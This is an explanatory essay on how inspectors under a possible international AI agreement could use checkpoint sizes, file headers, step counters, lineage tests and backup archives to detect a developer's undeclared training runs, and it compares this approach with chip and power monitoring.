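# Storage growth, checkpoint sizes and backup archives as evidence of undeclared AI training

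## What training leaves in storage and what inspectors would compare it with

Storage evidence might show whether an AI developer has trained a model without reporting it. Training a large model writes very large files to disk repeatedly, and their size follows from the model's size. Under an agreement that limits training, a developer would report its training to inspectors, probably as computer logs. The inspectors could then search the developer's disks, backups and storage purchases for anything that the reported training does not explain. But files are easy to delete, shrink and carry off, and a large developer's disks also hold a lot of unrelated data. It is unclear how much such a check would find, and little has been written about it.

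### Training runs and checkpoints

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters ("weights" means nearly the same), and the biggest models have a trillion or more. A training run finds good values for them. Specialised chips called accelerators, mostly GPUs, pass a batch of text through the model, measure how wrong its predictions were, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with batch after batch. A big run takes weeks or months on thousands of accelerators working in step.

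Between steps, the training algorithm keeps a few extra numbers for each parameter, typically running averages of recent adjustments. These numbers are called the optimizer state, and they usually take up several times as much space as the parameters.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's state during or after training. A full checkpoint holds the weights and the optimizer state, so training can resume from it. A weights-only checkpoint is enough to run the model but not to continue training exactly as before.

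Developers save checkpoints often, mainly because hardware breaks. Thousands of accelerators work in step, so one faulty chip or cable can halt the whole run and lose the work done since the last save. A run can also go wrong without crashing, for example when the error suddenly climbs, and engineers then want to return to an earlier point and try again with different settings. Researchers also test checkpoints to track the model's progress, start new experiments from them, and at the end turn one into the product. A checkpoint saved in case of hardware failure loses its value within hours, once a newer one exists, but the final weights are the purpose of the run, and even an undeclared run would need to keep a copy of them somewhere to be worth doing.

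### Where the data can sit

During training, the parameters and optimizer state sit in accelerator memory, which is fast but scarce and loses its contents when the power goes off. Each accelerator holds only a slice of a large model, so a save starts with many chips copying out their own slices. In a method now common on big clusters, the accelerators pause only while they copy their slices into their servers' ordinary memory. They then resume training while the servers' processors write the copy to persistent storage.

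A checkpoint is often saved first to a local drive, a solid-state disk inside one of the servers. Microsoft's Nebula software, for instance, puts a copy on a neighbouring server's drive so that the run can continue if one machine fails, and later sends another to object storage in case several fail together. Object storage keeps each file whole under a name, costs relatively little and suits data that is kept but seldom changed. Many clusters also have a shared file system, a pool of disks that every server can read and write, where researchers do most of their daily work.

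Data centers may also keep data in backups and archives. A backup is a second copy used to restore lost data, and its owner normally overwrites it after a set period. An archive holds data that the owner has moved to cheap long-term storage, often tape, and intends to keep. A checkpoint may therefore exist in several of these places at once, or in only one of them for ten minutes. Inspectors who saw only the shared file system would miss a run that saved its checkpoints to local drives and sent its final weights straight to tape.

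### The two lists

On a large cluster, software called a scheduler divides the accelerators among many users and keeps a record of each job, including who ran it, on which chips, when and for how long. These job records are the natural basis for a declaration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which data centre operators show that a large enough share of their chip-hours did not go into a big training run. This would include a registry of the workloads running. One of the 28 candidate mechanisms in Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would require high-risk organisations to keep an auditable record of meeting notes, code changes and compute workloads, and to hand over selected parts on request. The declarations in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues,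 2025) also cover the model weights, training data and training code.

Proposals like these would give inspectors a list of declared training runs. In a storage check, inspectors also list the models they find on the developer's disks and tapes, and look for a declared run that could have produced each one. The run must have trained a model of that size, at about that time, on enough accelerators. A stored model with no matching run is a discrepancy. If inspectors are not allowed to open individual files, they could use a storage balance, which compares the change in total stored data with the amount that declared activity explains.

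Secrecy partly determines how much detail the second list could hold. Model weights are among the most valuable things an AI developer owns, and Baker and colleagues want declarations to go through technology that lets an inspector test a claim without seeing the material behind it. A list of stored models might therefore include only sizes, dates and owners. Inspectors could use these details to question a file, but would often need more information to resolve the question.

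Many discrepancies would be innocent. A developer may have downloaded a public model, received one from a partner or kept one that it trained before the agreement began. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports the same problem in an experiment with a different kind of evidence. It compared the electrical current that a chip draws with recordings of declared workloads, to test whether the chip was doing declared work rather than whether it was training. Undeclared non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. Hidden training, honest training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so the score could not separate them. A storage check would also look for departures from what was declared, so it would have the same weakness unless developers also declared the models they had obtained by means other than training.

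A discrepancy is a reason to ask the developer for an explanation. Baker and colleagues describe responding to ambiguous findings in steps, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation of the people or facilities concerned, and then temporary pauses of a cluster or partial penalties. For investigations, Scher's catalogue includes international search warrants for properties, files and computers. He points out that researchers tend to leave written records because they benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments.

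### Accurate declarations and complete ones

Baker and colleagues say that verification has to check that declarations are "correct and complete", and checking each requires different work. A declaration is correct if the developer did what it reports. They consider it complete if it omits no large clusters and no large uses of the clusters that inspectors know about.

Accuracy is the easier of the two to check because the developer has named a specific run. The inspector can ask for its code and data and have a trusted data centre repeat part of it to see whether the results match. Stored checkpoints help because the repeated portion has to reproduce them. It is odd for a declared run to have left no checkpoints, but the developer may have deleted them.

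When inspectors check whether a developer's declarations are complete, they have no named run to start from. They have to show that no undeclared run exists anywhere, and the developer chooses where to hide one. A search that finds nothing is evidence only to the extent that it would have found a hidden run. Suppose inspectors put the chance of a hidden run at 10%, and a search finds nothing. If that search had a 50% chance of detecting a hidden run, the chance that one exists falls to about 5%. If it had a 90% chance, the figure falls to about 1%. Nobody yet knows which of these detection rates is closer to the truth for storage searches.

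*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts how International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, particularly before the 1990s, concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Each undeclared programme was abandoned or discovered before it produced a weapon, but Iraq came close despite inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the safeguards, which have had no known major failure since. Stored data from AI training would, if anything, be harder to track than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation, whereas stored data takes up little space and looks like any other stored data from the outside.

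Baker and colleagues divide completeness into two parts: undeclared uses of known clusters, and hidden clusters. Storage is mainly evidence of undeclared use. It could occasionally point to a hidden cluster, if a developer trained a model at a secret site and then copied it to a known one to use it, because the copy would not match any declared training run. A developer with enough chips to run the model at the secret site would not need to copy it.

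A test of completeness needs, above all, a record that the developer did not write for the inspectors. Job records don't meet this need, because the developer runs the scheduler and can drop an entry. Power use is better evidence than job records. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting training from a meter on the whole facility, without trusting the operator. On simulated data, the method caught at least 96% of training runs that an operator had passed off as ordinary model use, with a 1% false-alarm rate, as long as the operator did not try to disguise the power signal. Storage falls between job records and power use, because the developer can wipe the disks but writes checkpoints because the run needs them, whatever it plans to tell an inspector.

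### Which agreements would need the check

Baker and colleagues note that a cap on the number of chips a company or country may own can be enforced without checking what the chips are used for. That check matters for rules about use. A limit on large training might forbid runs above a certain amount of computation, or allow them only with approval, and inspectors would then look for large checkpoints. A ban on restricted research, Scher's term for research that an agreement prohibits, is harder to check this way because some of that research may involve only small models and small files. The draft treaty that Scher works from both controls chips and restricts research, on the reasoning that better algorithms and data would otherwise keep AI advancing on the remaining chips.

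No agreement of either kind was in force at the end of November 2026. The American and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview about an October proposal to stop frontier training for roughly ten years by making only chips that cannot train new models. The two governments did have a dialogue, announced in September, and a plan for a channel to report dangerous incidents. The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect those talks to reach comprehensive AI governance. After the two presidents met again in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That understanding does not concern training, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military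 SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the meeting. The same report quotes President Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

A bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders would make developers of advanced AI suspend that work until regulators had set safety requirements, and would permanently ban superintelligence. He plans to revive it in January, when the new Congress convenes, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The same day Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the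 outline includes independent evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access". These evaluators could perhaps look at storage, though the article doesn't mention it.

The inspectors and their powers are therefore hypothetical. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari set aside whether a treaty is politically achievable and ask what inspections it would need. Drawing on a database of 33 arms control treaties, they propose continuous remote monitoring as the main layer, with on-site visits prompted by an anomaly, a state's request or a routine schedule. A search of a developer's storage would most naturally take place during one of those visits.

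### The example run

The later arithmetic uses a hypothetical developer that is under an agreement and has declared all its training except one run. That run trains a model of 1 trillion parameters on 16,000 accelerators for 60 days. It counts as large-scale use, by which Baker and colleagues mean thousands of AI chips for multiple months.

In a common set-up, a full checkpoint takes 14 bytes per parameter, with 2 for the weight and 12 for the optimizer state. For a model with a trillion parameters, a full checkpoint takes 14 terabytes (TB) and the weights alone take 2 TB. The developer has 240 petabytes (PB, 1,000 TB each) of storage, which is the capacity Meta reported for the storage system behind its Llama 3 training.

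| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 trillion |
| Accelerators | 16,000 |
| Length of the run | 60 days |
| Full checkpoint | 14 TB (14 bytes per parameter) |
| Weights-only checkpoint | 2 TB (2 bytes per parameter) |
| Developer's total storage | 240 PB |

Real runs differ on every line of this table. Bytes per parameter, in particular, depend on the developer's choice of number formats and optimizer, and a developer hiding a training run could choose them to mislead inspectors.

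## Why stored checkpoints could expose an undeclared run

Searching storage could expose an undeclared run because a developer can delete the run from its job records but will want to keep the model. Trained weights come only from training or from copying a model that someone else trained. If inspectors find a large model that no declared run produced, and the developer cannot show where else it came from, they have something close to direct proof of an undeclared run. They could find a checkpoint even a year after the run, if the developer kept it, whereas a power meter has to be in place during the run.

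A full checkpoint, which includes optimizer state, is stronger evidence than weights alone. Companies usually publish only a model's weights, so a developer holding the optimizer state of an unknown trillion-parameter model could not easily claim to have downloaded it. Developers would also find it hard to do a long run without saving optimizer state. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a paper on checkpointing software, describes it as essential for restarting training, and *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that leaving it out can cause large spikes or noisy adjustments when training resumes.

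Training is also visible to the companies that sell storage. Lockwood (2025), of the storage company VAST Data, studied more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 commercial training jobs, using operating data logged by the storage systems. He wanted to know how much bandwidth checkpoints need, and he presumably knew which customers were training models, so his study doesn't show how well an inspector could detect an undeclared training job.

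### How many bytes each parameter takes

A checkpoint's size is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes stored for each one. The example run's 14 bytes per parameter come from the usual way of training large models, which uses the Adam algorithm and stores numbers at two levels of precision.

For every batch of text, the chips work out a gradient for each parameter, a number that gives the direction and strength of the adjustment it needs. Gradients from single batches are noisy. Adam therefore keeps two running averages per parameter, one of recent gradients (the first moment) and one of their squares (the second moment), and uses both to set the size of each adjustment. The chips do most of their calculation in 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each and are quick to process. But a 16-bit number is too coarse to register many small adjustments, so the software also keeps a 32-bit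 copy of every weight, at 4 bytes, and adjusts that. The moments are normally 32-bit numbers too. This gives:

2 (16-bit weight) + 4 (32-bit copy) + 4 (first moment) + 4 (second moment) = 14 bytes per parameter

*TierCheck* (2026) also arrives at 14 bytes per parameter, and *LLMTailor* implies the same figure by putting a checkpoint at no less than seven times the size of the 16-bit model. Some engineers use 16 bytes. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) adds 2 bytes for the gradient because it counts the memory needed for training, and Lockwood uses 16 as a rule of thumb for checkpoints as well. The chips calculate new gradients at every step, so a checkpoint saved between steps can leave them out. For the example run, the two conventions give 14 TB and 16 TB.

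Little else affects the total. Mazzie (2026), in *Take a Break*, lists the state of the random-number generator and some metadata among a checkpoint's contents, but these are tiny by comparison. He also notes that using more GPUs does not shrink a checkpoint. *DataStates-LLM* reports that checkpoints written by DeepSpeed, a common training library, grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the model and with the square of its width. The formula predicts this, since most weights are in matrices that gain both rows and columns as the model widens.

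A large checkpoint is rarely a single file because the chips save their slices separately, so inspectors would have to add up the sizes of all the files in a folder before applying the formula.

### A check against published sizes

MLPerf Storage is an industry benchmark that measures how well storage systems handle AI work. Version 2.0, from 2025, added a test of saving and loading checkpoints for four sizes of model. MLCommons, the consortium that runs the benchmark, publishes the size of each checkpoint. *The MLPerf Storage Benchmark and Lustre* (Wilson and De Salvador, 2026) lists the layer dimensions of each model. The parameter counts below follow from those dimensions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word).

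| Model | Parameters | At 14 bytes each | In binary units | MLCommons' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8.03 billion | 112 GB | 105 GiB | 105 GB |
| 70B | 69.9 billion | 978 GB | 911 GiB | 912 GB |
| 405B | 405.8 billion | 5,682 GB | 5,292 GiB | 5.29 TB |
| 1T | 1,183 billion | 16,564 GB | 15,427 GiB | 15 TB |

The figures match if MLCommons uses "GB" to mean gibibytes (GiB), a binary unit about 7% larger than a gigabyte, and "TB" to mean 1,000 GiB. Test logs in *MLPerf Storage*, a guide from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), support this reading. In one test, saving the 8B checkpoint took 19.6 seconds at 5.34 GiB per second, which comes to 104.9 GiB. MLCommons also reports that the optimizer takes up 90 of the 105 GB in the smallest model's checkpoint and 13.2 of the 15 TB in the largest's. In the same units, both optimizer figures work out to 12 bytes per parameter.

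The checkpoint size of the largest model is harder to explain. Vaske (2025), who helped to develop the benchmark, gives it as 18,000 GB in *Emerging storage requirements for the evolution of AI workloads*. Wilson and De Salvador also give 18 TB, as does MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. These figures probably come from an earlier definition of the model. Zheng (2025), in *Running LLM Checkpointing Benchmark using DLIO*, described a version from February 2025 that had no setting for sharing matrices within the attention part of each layer, a common way to save space. Without sharing, the same dimensions give 1.33 trillion parameters and a checkpoint of 18.6 TB, or about 17,300 GiB. Zheng's figure was 17 TB. His sample log for the 70B model also fits this explanation, because it records 1,043 GB and the dimensions without sharing give 1,042 GiB.

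A model labelled "1T" has 1.18 trillion parameters in one version and 1.33 trillion in another. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0*, on the results of September 2026, gives the figure as 1.25 trillion. An inspector who relied on labels and assumed decimal units could be wrong by a quarter or more even if the developer had not tried to hide anything.

The close match gives the formula limited support because MLPerf's checkpoints are synthetic. The benchmark fills memory with data of the right size and saves it without training a model, so the match shows only that storage engineers size checkpoints by the same rule. The DeepSpeed measurements in *DataStates-LLM* are better evidence for real training software, but they come from researchers' test runs and provide little evidence about the largest developers' secret set-ups.

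### Other optimizers and number formats

Developers have good reason to use fewer than 14 bytes per parameter, because accelerator memory is expensive and the optimizer state fills much of it. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes training software that can store Adam's two moments in 16-bit or 8-bit form, which reduces their combined size from 8 bytes per parameter to 4 or 2. The calculation still runs at higher precision.

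Developers can also drop the 32-bit copy. *M+Adam* (2026) lists a version of Adam that keeps only 16-bit weights and 16-bit moments, for 6 bytes per parameter. This version rounds each adjusted weight up or down at random, so that small adjustments still count on average. In *FlashOptim*, Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compress the state further and cut Adam's memory from 16 bytes per parameter to 7, or to 5 if the software discards each gradient right after using it. They report no loss of model quality, and checkpoints less than half the usual size. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) presents an optimizer that keeps moments for only a chosen subset of the parameters.

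| What the checkpoint holds for each parameter | Bytes | Size for the example run | Parameters if the size is 5.67 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight, 32-bit copy, 32-bit moments | 14 | 14 TB | 405 billion |
| The same, with 16-bit moments | 10 | 10 TB | 567 billion |
| The same, with 8-bit moments | 8 | 8 TB | 709 billion |
| 16-bit weight and 16-bit moments only | 6 | 6 TB | 945 billion |
| FlashOptim's compressed Adam | 5 | 5 TB | 1.1 trillion |
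| 16-bit weight only | 2 | 2 TB | 2.8 trillion |

Honest developers will adopt these methods to save money, so a small checkpoint is not evidence of cheating. But an inspector who assumed 14 bytes per parameter and found a 5 TB checkpoint from the example run would estimate that the model had 357 billion parameters, about a third of its real size. If the agreement applied only to models above 500 billion parameters, the inspector would wrongly conclude that it did not cover this one.

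### Working back from a file to a model

As the last column of the table shows, size alone cannot identify a model. A 5.67 TB checkpoint could be a 405-billion-parameter model with ordinary optimizer state, or the bare weights of a model seven times larger. *Beyond Throughput* (Zheng, 2025) gives a range of 1 GB to 16 TB for language models' checkpoints and 1 to 20 TB for their training text, so a folder of the right size could easily hold training data instead.

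An inspector can usually tell from a file's header whether a checkpoint is full or holds only weights. In safetensors, a widely used format for weights, the header lists the name, shape and number format of every tensor (a block of numbers, such as one weight matrix). Other formats keep the same information in a separate index. Adam's moments are often named `exp_avg` and `exp_avg_sq`, and their presence shows that the checkpoint is full. The inspector can then calculate the bytes per parameter from the number formats.

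The shapes of the weight matrices give the parameter count without any assumption about bytes per parameter. In the benchmark's 405B model, each layer has attention matrices with about 0.57 billion parameters and three 16,384 by 53,248 matrices with another 2.62 billion. The 126 layers therefore hold 401.6 billion parameters. The tables that convert tokens to numbers and back add 4.2 billion, for a total of 405.8 billion.

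An inspector can also check the header by calculating the file's expected length from the matrix shapes and the bytes per number, then comparing it with the actual length. A developer could still write a false header that passed this check, for example by splitting or relabelling the matrices, though this would be hard to explain as a mistake. The developer could also use a private format with no header and keep the layout in its own code. In either case, the inspector would need to load the file and see whether it ran as a language model.

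### From parameters to computation

Many proposed limits apply to the amount of computation in a training run, which depends on both the model's parameter count and the amount of text used to train it. Training a standard model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. A trillion-parameter model therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 1 trillion tokens and twenty times as many to train on 20 trillion, although its checkpoint is the same size in both cases.

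If each accelerator in the example run sustains 400 trillion operations per second, 16,000 of them would perform about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations over 60 days, enough to train the model on 5.5 trillion tokens. The 14 TB total does not indicate how much computation or data the run used.

The gap is wider for mixture-of-experts models, which divide each layer into many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few of them for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. At 14 bytes per parameter, its full checkpoint would be 9.4 TB, the same as for a standard model with as many parameters, but training it takes about one eighteenth as much computation per token. The header would normally show how many experts there are, but developers usually keep the number used at a time in a separate configuration file, so an inspector would need that file or the training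 code.

The step count in a checkpoint helps show how much training has been done. The Adam optimizer uses this count to correct its averages early in a run, so a full checkpoint normally includes it. Multiplying the number of steps by the tokens in each batch gives the tokens processed. With batches of 16 million tokens, the example run would finish at about step 346,000. Some training software also saves the batch size and other settings. Where it doesn't, the inspector has to get them from the code or the developer.

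Two checkpoints from the same run are more useful than one. If two from the example run were saved a day apart, their step counters would differ by about 5,760. Those steps would process 92 billion tokens and require 5.5 × 10²³ operations, which would take about 16,000 accelerators a day at the assumed speed. Inspectors could then ask which 16,000 accelerators did this work and what the job records listed for them that day.

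A developer that expected a search could reset or edit the counter, or keep only the weights, which carry no counter. A developer that starts from an existing model may also reset the counter for ordinary reasons, so that it covers only the latest stage. A low count therefore proves little, although a high count is good evidence of a long run.

### Matching a found model to a declared run

Inspectors who find a model would first calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. If the hash matches that of a declared model, the inspectors have accounted for the file. A failed match is much less conclusive, because the file may still come from a declared run. A developer changes the hash whenever it converts a model to another number format or divides it into files differently. A declared run may also produce thousands of intermediate checkpoints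 that nobody hashed, although some proposals would register every one in advance.

If no declared run trained a model with the same number of layers, width and vocabulary as a stored checkpoint, the checkpoint probably did not come from a declared run. A match is only weak evidence that it did, because developers reuse architectures, and a developer hiding a run could copy the architecture of a declared one.

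That leaves two possibilities with very different consequences. The developer may have fine-tuned a declared model (trained it a little further on new data, perhaps for a few hours on a few chips) or trained a new model from scratch. Researchers have developed statistical tests to distinguish these cases, mostly to catch companies that copy other people's models.

Before training begins, software fills a model with random numbers, and training does not fully erase them. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use the remaining traces to test whether two models started from different random numbers. The internal units of a network have no natural order, so shuffling them produces a copy that works exactly like the original. If two models are independent, the first should resemble the second no more closely than the first model's shuffled copies do. The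 chance that an independent model resembles the second more closely than all of 999 shuffled copies is 1 in 1,000. This probability is valid whatever data the developers trained on, and the tests still worked when one model had been heavily fine-tuned.

The signal can be extremely strong. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) looks for patterns left by the starting numbers and compares LLaMA-2 with models that others built from it. For Vicuna, which was trained on a further 370 million tokens, the probability of a chance match was about 10⁻⁹⁶. The paper also continued training related and unrelated models on the same text. Existing methods largely detected the similarity of the text, while the new method still identified the true descendants. However, 370 million tokens is less than a hundredth of a percent of what the example run would use, so the LLaMA-2 results do not show that the traces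 would survive retraining on that scale.

Reported error rates are low but come from small samples. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports that existing tests that compare weights all separated related from unrelated models perfectly on simple benchmarks. The paper's own test gives each pair of models a score, where 1 is a perfect match. In one trial with very small networks, 75 related pairs scored close to 1 and 84 unrelated pairs scored lower, but all the related networks descended from just three originals. When the weights of GPT-2, a small older language model, were converted to 6 or 8 bits, the score still averaged 0.999 across only six models. When 30% to 70% of the weights were removed, it averaged 0.937 across only nine models, with a low of 0.855.

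The chance of a false match rises with the number of comparisons. Suppose a developer has declared 200 models, and each comparison has a 1% chance of a false match. If the comparisons are independent, a model trained in secret would match at least one declared model by accident 87% of the time. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore requires stronger evidence as the number of candidates rises. To keep the overall risk at 1%, the closest of 200 candidates would have to pass a test with a 0.005% chance of a false match.

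Inspectors may also need to know which of two related models came first. If an undeclared checkpoint is the parent of a declared model, the declaration left out the earlier and probably larger stage of training. *Witness Overlap* (2026) infers which model came first by comparing how the weights of each differ from those of a third member of the same family. Inspectors would also need to distinguish models that share a parent from models that merely belong to the same series, a problem that *Who Built This Model?* (2026) addresses.

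These tests fit treaty verification less well than the published results suggest, because a developer with a hidden run would want its new model to look like a descendant of a declared one, and the robustness tests described here do not cover that. A plagiarist has the opposite aim, to make a related model look unrelated. *FNF* (2026) describes how reordering and rescaling the weights can do this without changing the model's output. Zhu and colleagues built a version of their test to resist such tricks, though that version does not give exact probabilities.

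The developer could also make the resemblance genuine by starting from a declared model and training it on trillions more tokens. If the traces survived, a lineage test would correctly show that the new model descends from the declared one, and the inspectors might classify it as routine fine-tuning. A lineage test does not measure how much training separates two models, so inspectors would need the step counter or other evidence before accepting descent as an explanation.

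### If the storage is encrypted

All of this works only if inspectors can read the files. Large developers encrypt much of their storage for ordinary security reasons. Without the key, inspectors can't read an encrypted checkpoint's header, counter or weights, or tell the file apart from an encrypted email archive of the same length.

Encryption leaves some information exposed. Standard encryption barely changes a file's length, so 14 TB of checkpoint data becomes about 14 TB of encrypted data. If the developer encrypts files one at a time, their sizes and dates usually stay visible, but if it encrypts whole disks, an outsider sees only full disks. Encryption also doesn't hide the pattern of checkpoint writing, which Mazzie describes as large sequential writes in sharp bursts from very many processes at once. Logs like those Lockwood used might therefore show when checkpoints were being saved,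 if inspectors could trust the logs.

Encryption is less of an obstacle on a working cluster, because the servers decrypt files to use them. An inspector who works through the developer's system, with the developer's cooperation, sees ordinary files. Encryption is a greater obstacle when the disks are not in use, when the developer says it has lost the keys, or when a cloud data centre's customers hold the keys and the operator cannot read the data.

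An agreement could put the burden on the developer, for instance by counting it as a discrepancy when the developer cannot or will not unlock a large body of data. But a lot of data can be unreadable for innocent reasons. If just 1% of the example developer's 240 PB were unreadable for such reasons, that 2.4 PB could hold 171 full checkpoints of the hidden model or 1,200 copies of its weights. The rule would work only if developers managed their encryption keys carefully, and they would need time to prepare before it took effect.

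### If the developer will not show its weights

Developers have a reason to refuse inspection even if they have nothing to hide. The example model's weights would fit on one small drive, so an inspector could copy them and leave with the result of 60 days of training on 16,000 accelerators. If the inspector works for a rival government, the developer's own government may refuse as well.

The least intrusive option is for developers to show inspectors only the checkpoint headers. The 405B model has about 1,100 tensors, so its header would be roughly 100 kilobytes, compared with more than 800 GB for the weights. Inspectors could use the header to count the parameters and tell a full checkpoint from bare weights. But it would also reveal the architecture, which the leading developers now treat as a secret, so they might agree only if a program read the header and gave inspectors only the totals.

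Lineage tests could also run inside the developer's building. They mostly compare the found model with the developer's declared models, so no other company has to supply its weights unless the developer claims it got the model from a partner. The inspectors would need only the result, but they would have to trust that the computer had run the right test on the right files, and the developer would have to trust that the computer leaked nothing else. Baker and colleagues propose ways to handle this kind of problem by testing a claim without seeing the material behind it.

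Some tests do not use the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* only requires querying each model and comparing the replies. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses the probabilities that models assign to text. A model fits its training examples unusually well, and models fine-tuned from it inherit some of that fit, so the method can infer a family tree from the pattern. In tests on 25 such trees, one version of the method recovered them better than any other method compared.

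Tests of this kind would protect the weights, but the developer would still control which model answers. A developer asked about a suspicious file could load a harmless fine-tuned model instead and let the inspectors query that. To rule this out, the inspectors would have to confirm that the answers came from the file on the disk. For example, equipment that both sides trust could hash the file and then load the model from it.

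## Why most verification proposals watch chips instead of storage

Researchers who design checks for AI agreements mostly want to monitor chips, despite what a checkpoint can reveal. Baker and colleagues explain why by comparing six resources that AI development needs: chips, training data, algorithms, skilled people, electricity and water. For each, they ask how specialised it is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. High-end chips are specialised and take up considerable space. Electricity needs large equipment but has countless other uses, while data and algorithms take up very little space. Stored models are not on the list, but they also take up very little space, so the objection to tracking data applies to them too.

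### The case for chips

The chips used to train a model cost far more than the drives needed to store it. The 16,000 accelerators in the example run would cost $480 million at $30,000 each, the price that Baker and colleagues use for Nvidia's H100. The finished weights would fit on a single 2 TB solid-state drive, which cost about $90 in 2024, and a full checkpoint would fit on seven.

Few companies can make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could therefore follow each new AI chip from the factory to a data centre. They could also follow disks, but nearly every business buys them, so most of what the inspectors learned would have nothing to do with AI.

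Inspectors can also add chips up. A chip can do only so much work in an hour, so inspectors who know how many chips a developer owns know the most it could have computed. The example run would use 23 million chip-hours (16,000 chips for 1,440 hours), and the developer would have to explain what those chips were doing instead. In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors calculate how many chip-hours the declared work explains:

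chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

An inspector can estimate the chip-hours that declared training required by dividing its total computation by the speed one chip achieves in practice. That speed is the chip's peak speed multiplied by its utilisation, the share of the peak it reaches on real work. If the estimate falls well short of the hours the chips were running, something is missing from the declaration. Storage has no comparable fixed total, because a developer can copy a file without using up the original, or delete it without having to account for the space.

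Chip monitoring can also be less intrusive. The disks that might hold a hidden model also hold emails, customer records and the developer's own secrets, whereas a power meter doesn't record what staff wrote or customers asked. Baker and colleagues favour tracking a specialised resource partly because it reduces inspectors' need to look at unrelated activities.

### What the main proposals include

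Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each meant to provide largely independent evidence. One uses security features inside AI chips, which could sign a record of each job. Two use devices separate from the chips. Network taps sample the data passing between chips, and sensors measure power and other physical signals. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

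This scheme uses stored files only to check what the developer has declared. Developers would keep training data and users' prompts for later checks, along with the checkpoints inspectors need to repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared run. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping prompts would add around 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model. They do not propose searching disks or tapes for undeclared models, and they use "backup" to mean things like duplicate tests and spare generators.

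The closest these proposals come to a storage search is a test of a cluster's memory. Monitoring equipment might upload enough data to fill most of the memory and then retrieve it. A cluster that returned all of it could not have been holding much else in memory. The same test would be hard to apply to disks. The example model's weights need only 1/120,000 of the developer's 240 PB, so inspectors would have to fill practically all of the storage to leave no room for them.

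Baker and colleagues also list supplementary checks, such as satellite images and financial audits, that inspectors can't rely on alone because they are too narrow or too easy to evade. A storage search would probably belong on that list, since a developer can delete the files. But Baker and colleagues note that evading a weak check can expose a violator to a stronger one. For instance, a developer that hid a data centre underwater might need help from one of the few companies that have built one, and that company's staff could report it. Likewise, removing every copy of a large model from a working storage system would require engineers who knew where the copies were, and any of them could become a whistleblower.

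Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals into 34 categories. Of these, 15 concern facilities that inspectors already monitor, 11 concern new chips and 8 concern finding hidden ones.

| Type of check | Proposals that include it (out of 8) |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
| Registry of chip locations | 7 |
| Short-notice "challenge" inspections | 6 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 |
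| Satellite surveillance | 6 |
| Monitoring of power consumption | 5 |
| Whistleblower protections | 5 |
| Rerunning declared work | 3 |
| A category for storage, checkpoints or backups | 0 |

The earliest of the eight proposals, by Wasil and colleagues (2024), covers ten categories, including inspections of chip factories, financial intelligence and aerial surveillance. A 2025 proposal by Harack and colleagues covers 17, including monitoring devices on and around the chips and cryptographic proof of training.

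The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks because Koopmanschap and Barten merged similar policies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, another of the eight, contains up to a hundred policies by itself. Baker and colleagues discuss checkpoints at some length, yet no category mentions them. Other proposals could also cover storage under a broad heading such as on-site inspection.

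### Scher's catalogue

Scher comes closer to a storage search because he wants to verify limits on research, which leaves documents behind. Of his 28 mechanisms, 8 are for finding covert projects, 12 for monitoring declared organisations, 5 for checking how declared chips are used and 3 for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. He orders each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits.

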